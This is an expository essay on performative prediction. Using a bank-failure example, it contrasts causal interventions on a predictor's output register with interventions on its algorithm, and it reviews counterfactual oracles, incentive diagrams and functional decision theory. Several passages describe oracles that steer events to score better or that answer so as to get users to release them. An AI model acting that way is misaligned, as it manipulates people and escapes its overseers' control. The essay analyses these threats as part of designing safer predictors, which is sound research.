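# Intervening on a predictor's output register versus on its algorithm in causal models

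## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and how causal models describe a change

Some forecasts change the events they are about. If a trusted forecaster publishes a high chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction. Some designers of predictive AI systems would like to avoid it by asking for the forecast that would be right if the forecast had no influence. That forecast is hard to define because a deterministic program gives only one answer on a given input. Anyone who wants to say what would have happened with a different answer, or with no answer, has to decide which part of the world to imagine changed. The standard tool for making that decision explicit is the causal model, a set of equations that can be altered one at a time.

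In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry that forecasts change what they forecast to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that invalidated it. A forecast can also help make itself true. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves false, because drivers who hear that a road is empty fill it.

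Morgenstern thought this influence made correct public forecasts impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, showed that it doesn't always do so. Let g(f) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has published f. The published forecast is correct when f = g(f). If g is continuous, at least one such f exists, because the curve of g between 0 and 1 starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Such a forecast is called *self-consistent*, or a fixed point, meaning that it is correct given the effects of publishing it.

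*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always compute calibrated performative predictions efficiently (calibrated means, roughly, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time), but warns that these predictions are not always desirable. One reason is that there may be several of them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 correct, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 correct, and 0.8 also works, though precariously. The question doesn't determine which number the predictor reports, so something else settles the founder's prospects. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a worse case, in which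 a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the prediction bankrupts the company, and the system receives full reward for accuracy.

One response is a *no-influence predictor*, which is meant to report what would happen if its forecast had no effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests having an AI predict within a conjectured world where the AI either does not exist or does not affect anything else, so that it could not use an election forecast to swing the election. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because someone who has asked the question and read the answer is not, and never was, in a situation where nobody learns the answer. The objection seems right for a depositor deciding whether to join the queue outside the bank. But the no-influence forecast is still useful to a regulator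 who wants to know how sound the bank is apart from any panic, and to a designer who cares mostly about removing the predictor's reason to cause a panic.

### Structural equations and the do-operator

A structural causal model lists variables and gives each an equation for how it depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if somebody presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Once the outside inputs have values, the equations determine all the other variables. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

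To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. Suppose somebody gets a low flame without using the gas supply (the encyclopedia's example is kerosene and a match). The flame's equation is replaced by "flame = 1", and the meat comes out rare. The knob and the gas level both stay at 3, because the change travels only forward along the arrows. This intervention is usually written do(flame = 1). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the do-operator as removing every arrow into the variable that is set.

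Conditioning is a different operation. Someone who merely *observes* a low flame keeps all the equations and reasons backwards, perhaps to the conclusion that the cook turned the knob down. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest example in which the two operations disagree, along with a machine-checked proof that they do. Let U be a fair coin, coded 0 or 1, and let X and Y both copy it, so that X = U and Y = U. Then

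- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, since seeing X = 1 reveals that U = 1;
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2, since forcing X to 1 cuts it off from the coin and tells us nothing about Y.

A forecast on a screen and a second run of the same forecasting program have a common cause, and neither influences the other. Heitzig notes that conditioning and intervening give the same answer if a predictor treats a hypothetical report as supplied from outside, but give different answers once the predictor also models the process that produced the report.

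Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) apply these methods to performative forecasts in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. In their graph, the features of a case influence both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction also influences the outcome. For instance, a lender who predicts that an applicant will default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They want to estimate the expected outcome given the features and do(prediction = some value). In their simplest version, the outcome is a baseline plus a constant times the prediction.

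### The bank

The running example has the same linear form, with one extra route. A forecasting algorithm takes in data about a bank and returns a, its forecast of the chance that the bank fails. The algorithm is deterministic. Its forecast goes to an *output register* R, the physical place from which the outside world reads it, which one can picture as a public screen. The value r on the register is what depositors see. Meanwhile a lender to the bank runs its own *copy* of the algorithm, that is, another physical run on the same data, and gets t. Nobody at the lender looks at the screen. The equations are

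```
r = a
t = a      (same algorithm, same data)
chance of failure = 0.1 + 0.6r + 0.2t
```

The 0.1 is the chance of failure when there is no forecast. The term 0.6r is the added chance from depositors withdrawing money, and 0.2t is the added chance from the lender cutting credit. Either r or t can be *blank*, meaning no forecast, which counts as zero in the formula. The algorithm is deterministic, so all the randomness in whether the bank fails comes from the world.

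Suppose the algorithm returns a = 0.5. Depositors and the lender both receive 0.5, and the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the forecast is self-consistent. It is the only self-consistent forecast, because a = 0.1 + 0.8a has a single solution. If both had received 0.1 instead, the chance of failure would have been 0.18, and updating the forecast to 0.18 would have raised the chance to 0.244. Further updates converge on 0.5, each removing a fifth of the remaining gap.

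### Squared error

To say how good a forecast is, one needs a score. Let Y be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The squared error of a forecast f is (f − Y)², and lower is better. If the chance of failure is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If p does not depend on f, the forecaster can change only the first term, so the best report is f = p. A scoring rule is called proper if it makes the correct forecast the best report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on such rules assumes the forecaster has no influence over the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

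The assumption fails for the bank, because changing the forecast changes p and therefore both terms. The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 has a first term of zero, but its second term is 0.25, the largest value that p(1 − p) can take. At p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, that term is only 0.09. A forecast that pushes the bank towards near-certain failure or near-certain survival can therefore score better than an accurate one, even if it is somewhat inaccurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of improving a score learning (fitting the world as it is) and steering (changing the world so that it is easier to fit).

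A different scoring rule can only partly fix this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some scoring rules bring the best reports arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast. No scoring rule does this for events with more than two outcomes. Even where such a rule exists, it yields a self-consistent forecast, which is not what a no-influence predictor is supposed to give.

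### What "had it said 0.9" could mean

Steering depends on how the bank would have fared if the algorithm had returned 0.9, and the no-influence forecast depends on how the bank would fare if there had been no forecast. But the algorithm is deterministic and always returns 0.5 on this data, so it could not have returned anything else, at least not in the way that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails.

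We cannot condition on r = 0.9 here, because it has probability zero given the data, and the usual definition of conditional probability would divide by that zero. An intervention avoids the division because it can set a variable to a value that the variable's own equation would never produce. However, we must specify which variable to set, and in the bank's case there are two places to make the change.

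The change could be made at the register. If somebody overwrites the screen, depositors see 0.9 but the lender's copy still returns 0.5, and the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.74. The change could also be made to the algorithm's result, wherever anyone computes it, which requires adding a variable for that result (an *algorithm node*) to the model. Depositors and the lender then both have 0.9, and the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.54 + 0.18 = 0.82. The phrases "had it said 0.9" and "had it said nothing" could each describe either kind of change.

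Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data collected under a deterministic predictor cannot, without further assumptions, identify the effect of other predictions, because each input only ever appears with one prediction. In records from many similar banks, r and t would always be equal, so the formula 0.1 + 0.8r, which gives the lender no role, would fit every record as well as the true one. Their most direct remedy is to add random noise to the forecast before release, which would recover the 0.6 in the bank example. But the noise changes the register and not the lender's copy, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the register. The result is no evidence that this is the change one ought to have meant.

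### Target world and choice variable

The designer of a no-influence predictor has to specify two things that are easily confused. The first is the *target world*, the actual or hypothetical world against which the forecast is scored. For an ordinary forecast of the bank, this is the actual world, where depositors have read the screen. For a no-influence forecast, it is a world in which the forecast is missing, and the designer has to specify where it is missing from. (Erasure designs try to make such a world actual occasionally, by scoring forecasts that nobody read.) The second is the *choice variable*, whatever the predictor, or the process that trains it, treats as free to vary when optimizing the score. It might be the number on the register, the result of the algorithm, or the weights of a neural network.

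A design can specify carefully which world a forecast is about but leave what training can optimise largely unspecified, or the reverse. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the two issues separately in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish the trained predictor from the output that a surrounding program releases, which may be a "no prediction" symbol. Their requirement concerning which world the forecast is about is that the predictor answer questions about the world given do(released output = q). A further requirement limits what training can optimise by forbidding the training process from rewarding or selecting a predictor because of what its released answers bring about.

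Everitt and colleagues mark the distinction in their diagrams, where squares stand for decisions and diamonds for scores. They analyse the counterfactual oracle, a design that is scored in a hypothetical world where no one reads its answer. The diamond belongs to that hypothetical world, and no path leads to it from the square through the actual world, so they conclude that the design removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, whether the conclusion holds depends on what the square stands for. If it stands for the number on the register, the conclusion holds, because depositors in the hypothetical world see a blank whatever that number is. If it stands for the result of the algorithm, the conclusion fails, because the lender in the hypothetical world still runs a copy, and a different result would change how much credit the bank gets.

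## Setting the output register while the computation stays the same

A *register intervention* changes what the outside world reads from a predictor and leaves the predictor's computation alone. In the bank model it takes three steps. Delete the equation r = a, which copies the algorithm's result to the screen. Write r = q in its place, where q is the chosen value. Then recompute whatever lies downstream of r, and nothing else. Only the chance of failure lies downstream of r. The algorithm still returns a = 0.5 and the lender's copy still returns t = 0.5, so the chance of failure is

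0.1 + 0.6q + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Setting the register to 0.9 gives the same 0.74 as before, and blanking it gives 0.2. Setting it to 0.5, the value it would have had anyway, changes nothing.

This intervention is logically consistent. The algorithm returns 0.5 while the screen shows 0.9, as would happen if somebody hacked the screen or a clerk mistyped the number. We would get a contradiction only if we kept r = a alongside r = 0.9, and the first step removed r = a.

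### The natural value and the imposed value

So far the letter r has stood both for the number that the algorithm would have put on the screen and for the number that somebody put there instead. Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, keep these apart by splitting the variable into two nodes. One node holds the *natural value*, which the variable would take if nobody interfered. The other holds the *imposed value*. The natural-value node inherits all the arrows that led into the original variable, as *Causal Inference* (2025) explains, and the imposed-value node inherits all the arrows that led out of it. No arrow joins the two. Variables downstream of the imposed value get new labels as a reminder that they belong to a hypothetical situation, so the bank's outcome Y becomes Y(0.9):

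```
data → a → R = 0.5              (natural value; no arrow leaves it)
       a → t = 0.5 → Y(0.9)
           r = 0.9 → Y(0.9)     (imposed value; no arrow enters it)
```

In a medical study, the natural value might be the treatment a patient would have chosen, and the imposed value the treatment the doctors gave. Keeping both in the graph is useful because the imposed value may depend on the natural one, which Richardson and Robins allow. Many policies for releasing forecasts have this form, such as adding noise to a forecast, rounding it, or withholding it whenever it exceeds 0.8. Each policy takes the natural value and puts something else on the register without changing the computation.

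Two properties connect the split graph to observable quantities. The first is consistency. If the natural value equals the imposed value, the hypothetical outcome is the actual outcome. For example, when R = 0.5, Y(0.5) = Y. The second is what Richardson and Robins call modularity. In its simplest form, it applies when the variable and the outcome have no common cause, and it says that Y(x) has the same distribution as Y among the cases where the variable took the value x without intervention. Modularity doesn't help with the bank, because the algorithm never returns 0.9 on this data, so there are no such cases, and because the algorithm's result also reaches the bank through the lender. Y(0.9) is still well defined, but estimating its distribution from records is a separate problem.

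### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The best-known design for a no-influence predictor actually blanks the register, at random. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start with an *oracle*, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions through a single output channel. They make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by giving an answer that would lead users to release it.

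In each episode the oracle gives an answer o to a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. An *erasure*, written E, then occurs with a small probability. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system stores it until the true value of F is available, then gives the oracle the score S(F, o) as its reward. The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

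The score must be proper, so that the oracle does best by answering with the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke build such scores from any strictly convex, differentiable function g:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

To see why this works, let m be the expected value of F. The expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at o. So the expected score is at most g(m), and it equals g(m) only when o = m.

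As with squared error, this works only if m does not depend on o. Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o (the outer E is expectation and the inner E is the erasure). The reward is zero in non-erased episodes whatever the answer, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. For the bank, this is the blank-screen figure of 0.2, provided that the lender's copy still returns 0.5.

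E(F | E) is a conditional expectation, but here it also gives the expected result of intervening to blank the register, because erasures happen at random. If staff erased forecasts mostly during market crises, an erasure would be evidence of a crisis, and E(F | E) would be too pessimistic an estimate of the result of blanking the register.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's only input was the company's identity. In an erased episode, company number i made a baseline profit of 26 − i. If the public read the forecast, the profit was 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 and a published forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network learned only from erased episodes.

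The squared error went to zero in episodes where the forecast was erased, but not in episodes where the public read it, because the network was predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had read the forecast. For the company with a baseline of 6, the no-influence forecast is 6, and publishing it leads to a profit of 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Once the network has learned all the baselines, each published forecast is too low by 0.3 times the baseline, so the average squared error of these forecasts should level off at about 19 if all companies come up equally often.

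The result is unsurprising, because a network that learns a table of 26 numbers cannot scheme, and no published forecast ever affected its training. The experiment clearly illustrates the difference between the targets, but it is weak evidence about how a highly capable oracle would behave.

The design also restricts what one can ask. The automated system must be able to judge the answer in the erased episodes, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the oracle's answer has been erased. The users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Because of such indirect effects, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends asking about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems at all.

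### Blank screens that exist only in a model

Erasures sometimes leave users without an answer. One can avoid this by leaving the real screen alone and describing the blank screen in a model. Everitt and colleagues do this with a *twin network*, a type of diagram from a 1994 paper by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl that places the actual world and a hypothetical world side by side. The two worlds share every variable that the change leaves alone, and the variables downstream of the change appear twice. For the bank, the shared part contains the data, a and t. The actual world has r = 0.5 and an outcome Y, and its twin has a blank screen and an outcome Y′. The reward compares the oracle's answer with Y′.

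A diagram with both outcomes lets us ask questions that Richardson and Robins deliberately leave out of theirs, such as whether a bank that failed after the screen showed 0.5 would also have failed with a blank screen. Suppose the bank fails when U, a random number between 0 and 1, is below its chance of failure. If both worlds use the same U, the answer is yes in 0.2/0.5 = 40% of such cases. If each world draws its own U, the answer is yes in only 20% of them. No experiment can show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same bank on the same day both with and without a forecast. Richardson and Robins therefore draw one hypothetical world at a time.

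A no-influence forecast requires only the chance of failure given a blank screen, which is 0.2 whether or not the worlds share U. The twin network is therefore a harmless way to specify the target, but using it to decide whether the forecast caused a particular bank's failure would require an assumption that can't be tested.

The twin network does not specify how to train the predictor, because nobody can observe Y′ on a day when the screen was not blank. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) addresses this with a learned model. From a record of what happens in the real world, the system learns how its surroundings respond to what it displays. It then uses the model to build a *planning world* that deliberately differs from the real one. In the oracle's planning world, people see a blank screen at every step, whatever the oracle answers. The system works out which answer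 would score best there as a prediction of the world two time steps later, and always displays that answer to its users on the real screen.

Holtman points out that the record contains no blank screens, so the model has to predict how people would react to something they have never encountered. Holtman suggests two remedies. One is to bring back random erasures, which in this setting are a form of exploration. The other is to use occasions when the oracle was answering a different question. If the screen showed a forecast for a shipping company, the bank's depositors learned nothing about their bank from it, so what they did that day may be a fair guide to what they would do if the screen were blank.

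Setting the register to "blank" may also be a poor guide to how the bank would do in a world without forecasters. Depositors who check the screen every morning could take a missing forecast as bad news, though they wouldn't take a forecast about shipping that way. The bank formula leaves out this effect by counting a blank as zero. In practice, the intervention includes any effect of the blank itself, so a designer who wants to exclude that effect may have to ask for something else.

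### Imposing a value on a released prediction

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking an AI for a forecast on the supposition that its output is deleted immediately. They treated the supposition as a condition, and noted that if it contradicts the AI's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues intervenes on the released output instead. Q(y | x) is the trained predictor's probability for a statement y given a context x, and Q̃(y | x) is the released output, which is "noprediction" when blank. Each binary digit of Q̃ is a variable in the causal model, so Q̃ is almost literally a register. The intervention do(Q̃(y | x) = q) sets the released output to q.

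The authors require that this intervention change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not its beliefs about the past. They define the past to include the training data and everything that could have caused them. In the bank example, someone who hears that a good forecaster has released a forecast of 0.9 will suspect that the bank's accounts were already in bad shape. But if the 0.9 was imposed from outside, it is no evidence about the accounts. A predictor that lowers its estimate of last quarter's reserves in response to do(Q̃ = 0.9) is therefore treating the intervention as an observation.

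Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this distinction with training examples in do-notation and with small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. They acknowledge that do-statements fall outside the formal language they define, and they leave a fully rigorous treatment to later work. So although they require a trained network to respect the boundary between past and future, no theorem in the paper guarantees that it will.

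The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of y given the context, the dataset and a prior. The released prediction is one of the variables in the world that this posterior describes, so unless a query fixes its value, the posterior averages over what the program might release. The posterior is therefore not automatically a no-influence forecast, even though nobody has rewarded the predictor for its effects. Suppose the posterior gives a 90% chance that the program will release 0.5 for the bank and a 10% chance that it will release nothing, and that neither event is evidence about the bank's health. Then the posterior probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. Getting the no-influence figure of 0.2 requires adding do(Q̃ = noprediction) to the query.

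The 2026 paper uses this second kind of query as a baseline for harm. Before releasing a forecast q, the program compares the predicted log-odds of a harmful event if it releases q with the log-odds if it releases nothing, and it withholds the forecast if the increase reaches a set threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) If the harmful event is the bank's failure, releasing 0.5 raises its log-odds by 1.39 and releasing 0.9 raises them by 2.43. The candidate for release is a self-consistent forecast, a q that equals the predictor's own answer given do(Q̃ = q), rather than the no-influence forecast. For the bank this means q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so q = 0.5.

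The no-influence forecast can also differ considerably depending on how many registers one blanks. The check before each release blanks the answer to a single query and leaves the rule for all other queries unchanged, so depositors might see no forecast for this bank but still read one about bank runs in general. When Bengio and colleagues define what makes a predictor dangerous overall, they use a baseline program that answers "noprediction" to every query. A designer has to specify which baseline to use.

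### Where the register ends

All these designs depend on deciding which physical things count as the register. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle affects the world only through its answers. Holtman counts the system's sensors and actuators as part of the environment, which puts the boundary at the edge of the hardware that does the computing. But an observer could also learn something about the forecast from a real machine's log files, running time, or power draw. One might object that a register intervention is only as well defined as this boundary.

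Everitt and colleagues concede that whether to merge or split variables is usually up to the modeller. In the bank example, the choice changes the answer. Suppose the forecast is also written to a log file, where it has the value k, and a few employees who read the log move their savings. Let the chance of failure be 0.1 + 0.55r + 0.05k + 0.2t. When every forecast is 0.5, the chance of failure is still 0.5. Blanking only the screen now lowers it to 0.225, while blanking both the screen and the log lowers it to 0.2.

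The modeller's freedom has limits, though. Everitt and colleagues also hold that a diagram should contain a path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. By that standard, a model that leaves out the log file is wrong about this bank. Someone who wants a forecast free of all the effects of this run's output has to find and blank every channel that carries them, which is a clear task but may be a hard one.

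Timing and power use are harder to handle. If the algorithm takes longer on troubled banks, anyone who knows when it finished can learn something even if the screen is blank. Engineers can pad the running time, or put the machine where nobody can measure it. But they cannot set the power draw freely without changing the computation, because drawing that power is part of running it. As the boundary moves inwards, a register intervention leaves less of the computation untouched. It seems best to draw the boundary where somebody could actually overwrite the value, so that people could carry out the intervention and check the model's predictions about it.

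### Learning a forecast's effect from records

Even if everyone agrees on where the register is, it may be impossible to learn from ordinary records what blanking it would do, because of the impossibility result for deterministic predictors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare the problem to fitting a regression with two perfectly correlated inputs, where any effect attributed to the forecast could equally be due to the data.

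They show that, in a linear model like the bank's, a method that ignores this problem and learns outcomes from the data alone, under one predictor, does worse under another. The extra error grows with the square of the forecast's influence and with the average squared difference between the two predictors' forecasts. For instance, a model fitted to records in which the screen always showed 0.5 will predict a 0.5 chance of failure. If the screen goes blank, the actual chance is 0.2. The error of 0.3 is the forecast's influence, 0.6, times the change of 0.5 in what the screen shows.

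Their analysis also assumes that a predictor affects outcomes only through the prediction it issues, so they treat changing the predictor and overwriting its prediction as equivalent. In the bank example, the two are not equivalent because of the lender's copy.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is identifiable under any of three conditions. All three require records of the predictions people received as well as the outcomes, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that data collection has to include both.

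One condition that lets an analyst separate the forecast's effect from the data's direct effect is that the predictor is more complicated than the direct effect. Suppose the outcome is αx + βf, where x is the data and f is the forecast, and the predictor computes f = γx² + ξx. An analyst who knows that the direct effect is linear can attribute any curvature in the outcomes to the forecast. If γ is not zero, the analyst can use that curvature to find β, and then find α. If γ = 0, the forecast is also linear in x, and many combinations of α and β fit equally well.

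Overparameterised models, which have more capacity than the relationship they are modelling requires, often meet this condition, but a predictor that is exactly right does not. Suppose the outcome is g₁(x) + βf(x), with β below 1, and every published forecast f(x) equals the expected outcome. Then f(x) = g₁(x)/(1 − β), so the forecast is proportional to the direct effect and β cannot be inferred. Inferring β here therefore depends on the predictor's errors, and a good forecaster may not make enough of them.

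Another condition is that the predictions come in separate categories. Suppose a regulator publishes a warning when the algorithm's forecast exceeds 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Banks just above and just below this threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it receive a warning. If failures jump at the threshold, the warning is the likely cause. This comparison is useful for no-influence forecasting because nothing is published below the threshold. It is reliable only near the threshold, unless the effects of the data and the warning add together.

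The authors tested these conditions on US census data, to which they added simulated effects of prediction. When the effect was not identifiable, giving the learning method the old predictions as an extra input made it worse at forecasting outcomes under a new predictor. Under each of the three conditions, the extra input made the method robust to the change of predictor. Because the effects were simulated, the tests show that ordinary supervised learning can recover an effect from finite data when the assumptions hold, but not whether the assumptions hold for real lenders or depositors.

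The remaining condition, randomness in the released predictions, requires the fewest assumptions about the shape of the effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses randomised tests, modelled on clinical trials and website A/B tests, to detect whether predictions influence outcomes at all. The theorem by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shows that such data identify the effect of a new predictor's outputs if the old predictor had some chance of releasing those same outputs on the same inputs. Noise spread over all possible values therefore covers every numerical forecast, while a small amount of noise around 0.5 covers only forecasts near 0.5.

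Neither kind of noise leaves the register blank. To estimate what happens without a forecast, a researcher must either assume that the effect of showing a number shrinks smoothly to the effect of showing none, or blank the register at random, as the counterfactual oracle does. Random blanking may also be easier to justify. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that randomising credit predictions would mean giving applicants random interest rates, which regulation currently prevents. People would surely object more to publishing random failure forecasts for a real bank than to occasionally publishing none.

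## Setting the algorithm's result everywhere it is computed

Blanking or randomising the screen doesn't change the lender's copy, but an *algorithm intervention* does, because it sets the algorithm node, the variable for the result of the computation itself. Such variables come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them for agents whose choices others can predict, and argued that a causal graph of physical events alone cannot represent their situation.

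### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. We know the exact physical state of both machines, but we haven't done the multiplication ourselves. If we then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, we will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

A standard rule of causal graphs seems to forbid this inference. If neither of two variables causes the other, and we know all their common causes and none of their common effects, then learning one should tell us nothing new about the other. The rule holds for an example in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), where Yudkowsky imagines sending copies of the same letter to Mars and Venus in sealed envelopes. Someone who hasn't read the letter can learn what is in the Venus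 envelope by opening the Mars one, but someone who read it before it left Earth learns nothing new from either. With the calculators, however, we can know everything about how they were made and their present state, and still learn about one display from the other.

Yudkowsky's solution is to add another common cause, a node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. The new node behaves much like an ordinary cause. Suppose that, for all we know, the product is equally likely to be 56,088 or 56,086, and that each calculator has a 1% chance of showing the wrong one. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, the odds are 99 to 1 that the product is 56,088 and the third calculator is wrong.

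An analyst who has the bank's data and the forecasting program, but hasn't run it yet, is in the same position. Suppose she thinks the program is equally likely to return 0.3 or 0.5. She should expect the number on the screen and the number at the lender to match unless a machine breaks down. But she already knows every physical common cause of the two numbers, so a purely physical graph would make r and t independent, with a 50% chance that they differ. The variable a in the bank equations, with its arrows to both r and t, gives her the right expectation, provided that it stands for the algorithm's result and not for an event inside one particular machine.

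### Timeless decision theory

The usual test case for these ideas is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

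*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects. The agent's act can't change what is already in the box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) extends the causal graph to represent the decision-maker as a computation, and recommends taking only one.

The procedure first adds a node for the unknown output of the agent's decision computation. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction, because the predictor made the prediction by working out what the same computation would output.

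The next step is to condition on what the agent knows about the starting state of the computation, including her beliefs and goals. This stops background factors from appearing to depend on her choice. In the smoking lesion problem, for instance, a gene gives people a taste for cigarettes and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent who knows that she likes cigarettes already has the evidence about her genes, so she learns nothing more about them from deciding to smoke.

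She then sets the node to one of her options and deletes the arrows into it. Yudkowsky shows why the deletion matters with an agent for whom action number i is worth i. The agent has worked out that action 7 is worth 7 and now considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picks action 6, that action must be worth at least 7, when it is worth only 6. Deleting the arrows stops the agent from reasoning backwards from its choice to the reasons for it. Likewise, when we set the algorithm's result to 0.9 in the bank example, the deletion stops us from inferring that the accounts must have been worse than they are.

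Finally, the agent recomputes everything downstream of the node. This includes the prediction, even though the predictor made it earlier, and any other consequences of the output that the agent already knows about. Recomputing them doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. She repeats the last two steps for each option and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

A critic whom Yudkowsky quotes wondered whether this assumes the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that a change to one instance of the computation changes the others. Yudkowsky replies with the example of the calculators. The reply seems to me only half successful, because it justifies including the node but not setting it. The example shows what we should believe about one calculator's display after seeing another's. The agent's physical act is still in the graph, so a causal decision theorist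 can accept the extra node and continue to set the act instead.

### The two formulas

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the successor that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. In slightly shortened notation, the causal and functional rules are

```
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]
FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E[ V | do(F(x) = a) ]
```

V is the value of the outcome, Act is the agent's physical act, and x is what she has observed. F(x) is a variable for the output of her own decision function given x. She doesn't need to know the output to have a variable for it, so the self-reference isn't a problem.

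We first apply the causal rule to Newcomb's problem, where p is the probability that the opaque box is full. Setting the act does not change p, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. The agent therefore takes both, whatever p is. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the opaque box empty.

Under the functional rule, setting F changes both the prediction and the act. If F returns "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. If F returns "both boxes", the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000.

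The two rules also treat observations differently. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, the agent sees that both are full, and the predictor decided whether to fill the second box by predicting what she would do on seeing both full. Under the causal rule, she conditions on the second box being full and compares $1,000,000 for taking it alone with $1,001,000 for taking both. Under the functional rule, she uses the observation only to select which node to set. If F(full) returned "both boxes", the predictor would probably have left the second box empty, so she takes only that box, even though she can see the money in the first.

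Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intervening on the act alone makes agents imagine things they know to be false. A causal decision theorist who took both boxes and got only $1,000 would say that the empty box would still have been empty if he had taken only that one. If the predictor is infallible, he is imagining a case in which it makes a mistake.

In one example, Death predicts people perfectly and will be waiting tomorrow in whichever of two cities a man goes to. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 he can buy a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of it. If he follows the causal rule, he turns the coin down. He treats Death's location as independent of his own, so he acts as if he already had at least a 50% chance of surviving, although he knows that Death is certain to find him without the coin.

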